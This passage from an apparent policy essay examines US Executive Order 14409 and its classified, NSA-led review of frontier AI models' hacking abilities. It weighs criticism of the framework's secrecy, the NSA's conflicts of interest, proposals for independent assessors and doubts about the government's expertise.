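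Some of the people who wrote the paper have an interest in its recommendations, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. These organizations assess AI models or risk management and could expect more work if audits became normal. The paper states that authorship doesn't imply an employer's endorsement. Accreditation could also protect established firms from new competitors, which would be unfortunate because the field is short of testers.

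### Executive Order 14409

The United States has chosen a more secretive system, in which the government itself does the testing. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The framework has to let a developer take these steps:

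1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities reach a certain threshold.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

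The director of the NSA decides what counts as a covered model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Thirty days is long enough for automated tests, even on a range as hard as Zero Energy, but not for a new human-participant experiment like RAND's, which took months just to collect its data.

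### What the government has done under the order

In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information on vulnerabilities that AI has found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The government finished the review framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

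The government has not published the framework. Observers had expected to see it because the order classifies the test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently hasn't cut off Britain's access completely, because AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

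Some details have leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the government must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

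The framework excludes open models, which is a serious gap because the attackers who used ARTEX in the autumn mostly chose open-weight Chinese models. The American government couldn't have expected Chinese developers to volunteer, but the exclusion also applies to American developers. Reflection's Beam falls outside the framework however good it is at hacking, so the public relies more on tests that Reflection arranged.

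Secrecy also gives a competitive advantage to companies that have read the framework, because they can plan their releases around it while smaller developers have to guess at its contents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* quotes Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, who objects that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Publishing the framework would address the disadvantage to smaller developers but not Ibrahim's objection, because the benchmarks are in the classified part.

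### One authority that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The order's wording only partly supports the claim that the director does both. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop the test and determine the threshold, then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model, and the Federation reads it as both. Even if it means only applying the threshold, the director still helps to set it, because the NSA is one of the three bodies responsible for it.

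The NSA also has interests of its own. It breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it could use the abilities it measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum signed three days after the order tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA's parent department has also been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February. An outside check would make the NSA's decisions easier to believe, although none of this shows that the agency would misjudge a model.

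The Federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess the models. The government pays these centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to work on its long-term problems. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense but considers both manageable.

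The centres would be independent of developers and of the market for security products, but less independent of the government, because the Pentagon sponsors them and would choose them. The centres could still catch technical errors, and a written disagreement between a centre and the NSA would at least give Congress something to investigate.

### The case for the order as written

The order's supporters can point out that a voluntary scheme was the only kind the president could set up quickly. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that mandatory licensing would have legally required a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review may help the government detect dangerous abilities earlier. No private auditor could match the NSA's long experience of hacking or its classified knowledge of foreign attackers. Keeping the NSA's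 test classified also protects it from contamination.

Another objection to compulsory testing came from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Shortly before the order, it warned that a government with coercive powers could hold models "hostage for political concessions". It preferred the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted since 2024.

A weakness of voluntary testing is that developers can refuse it, but events soon after the order made refusal look risky. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. The controls removed the models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and launched it broadly only after officials approved. The Center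 for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

The Center is a liberal think tank and a regular opponent of the administration, but critics on the right reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. These events took place before the framework was finished, and the export controls rested on other powers, so the events are better evidence that the government can pressure developers than that the framework works as a licence. But developers will remember what happened to Anthropic when they decide whether to volunteer.

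### Whether the government has the expertise

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Neither job requires a background in testing AI. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has no visible role, although it is the agency that helps civilian infrastructure operators with their security and the June order gave it several tasks.

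Concerns about expertise predate the task force. In June, the national security law publication Lawfare reported concern that the National Cyber Director, whom the NSA must consult on covered models, "lacks the expertise to lead" on the subject. A lack of technical knowledge at the White House makes it less likely that anyone there would question the measurements from the classified test, but it doesn't make them wrong, since the NSA runs the test.

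*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's council of science advisers to evaluate AI risks, including those to cybersecurity. It also plans to consult the developers of frontier models, who know the most about the subject but also have the most to gain from the task force's conclusions. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027.

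A shortage of money and staff may limit the agencies more than a lack of knowledge. The order came with no new funding, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for developing the test. Making the review compulsory wouldn't solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, under a proposal for mandatory testing by the civilian centre, developers could release a model anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would restrain developers only to the extent that the centre had the people and tools to keep up with them.
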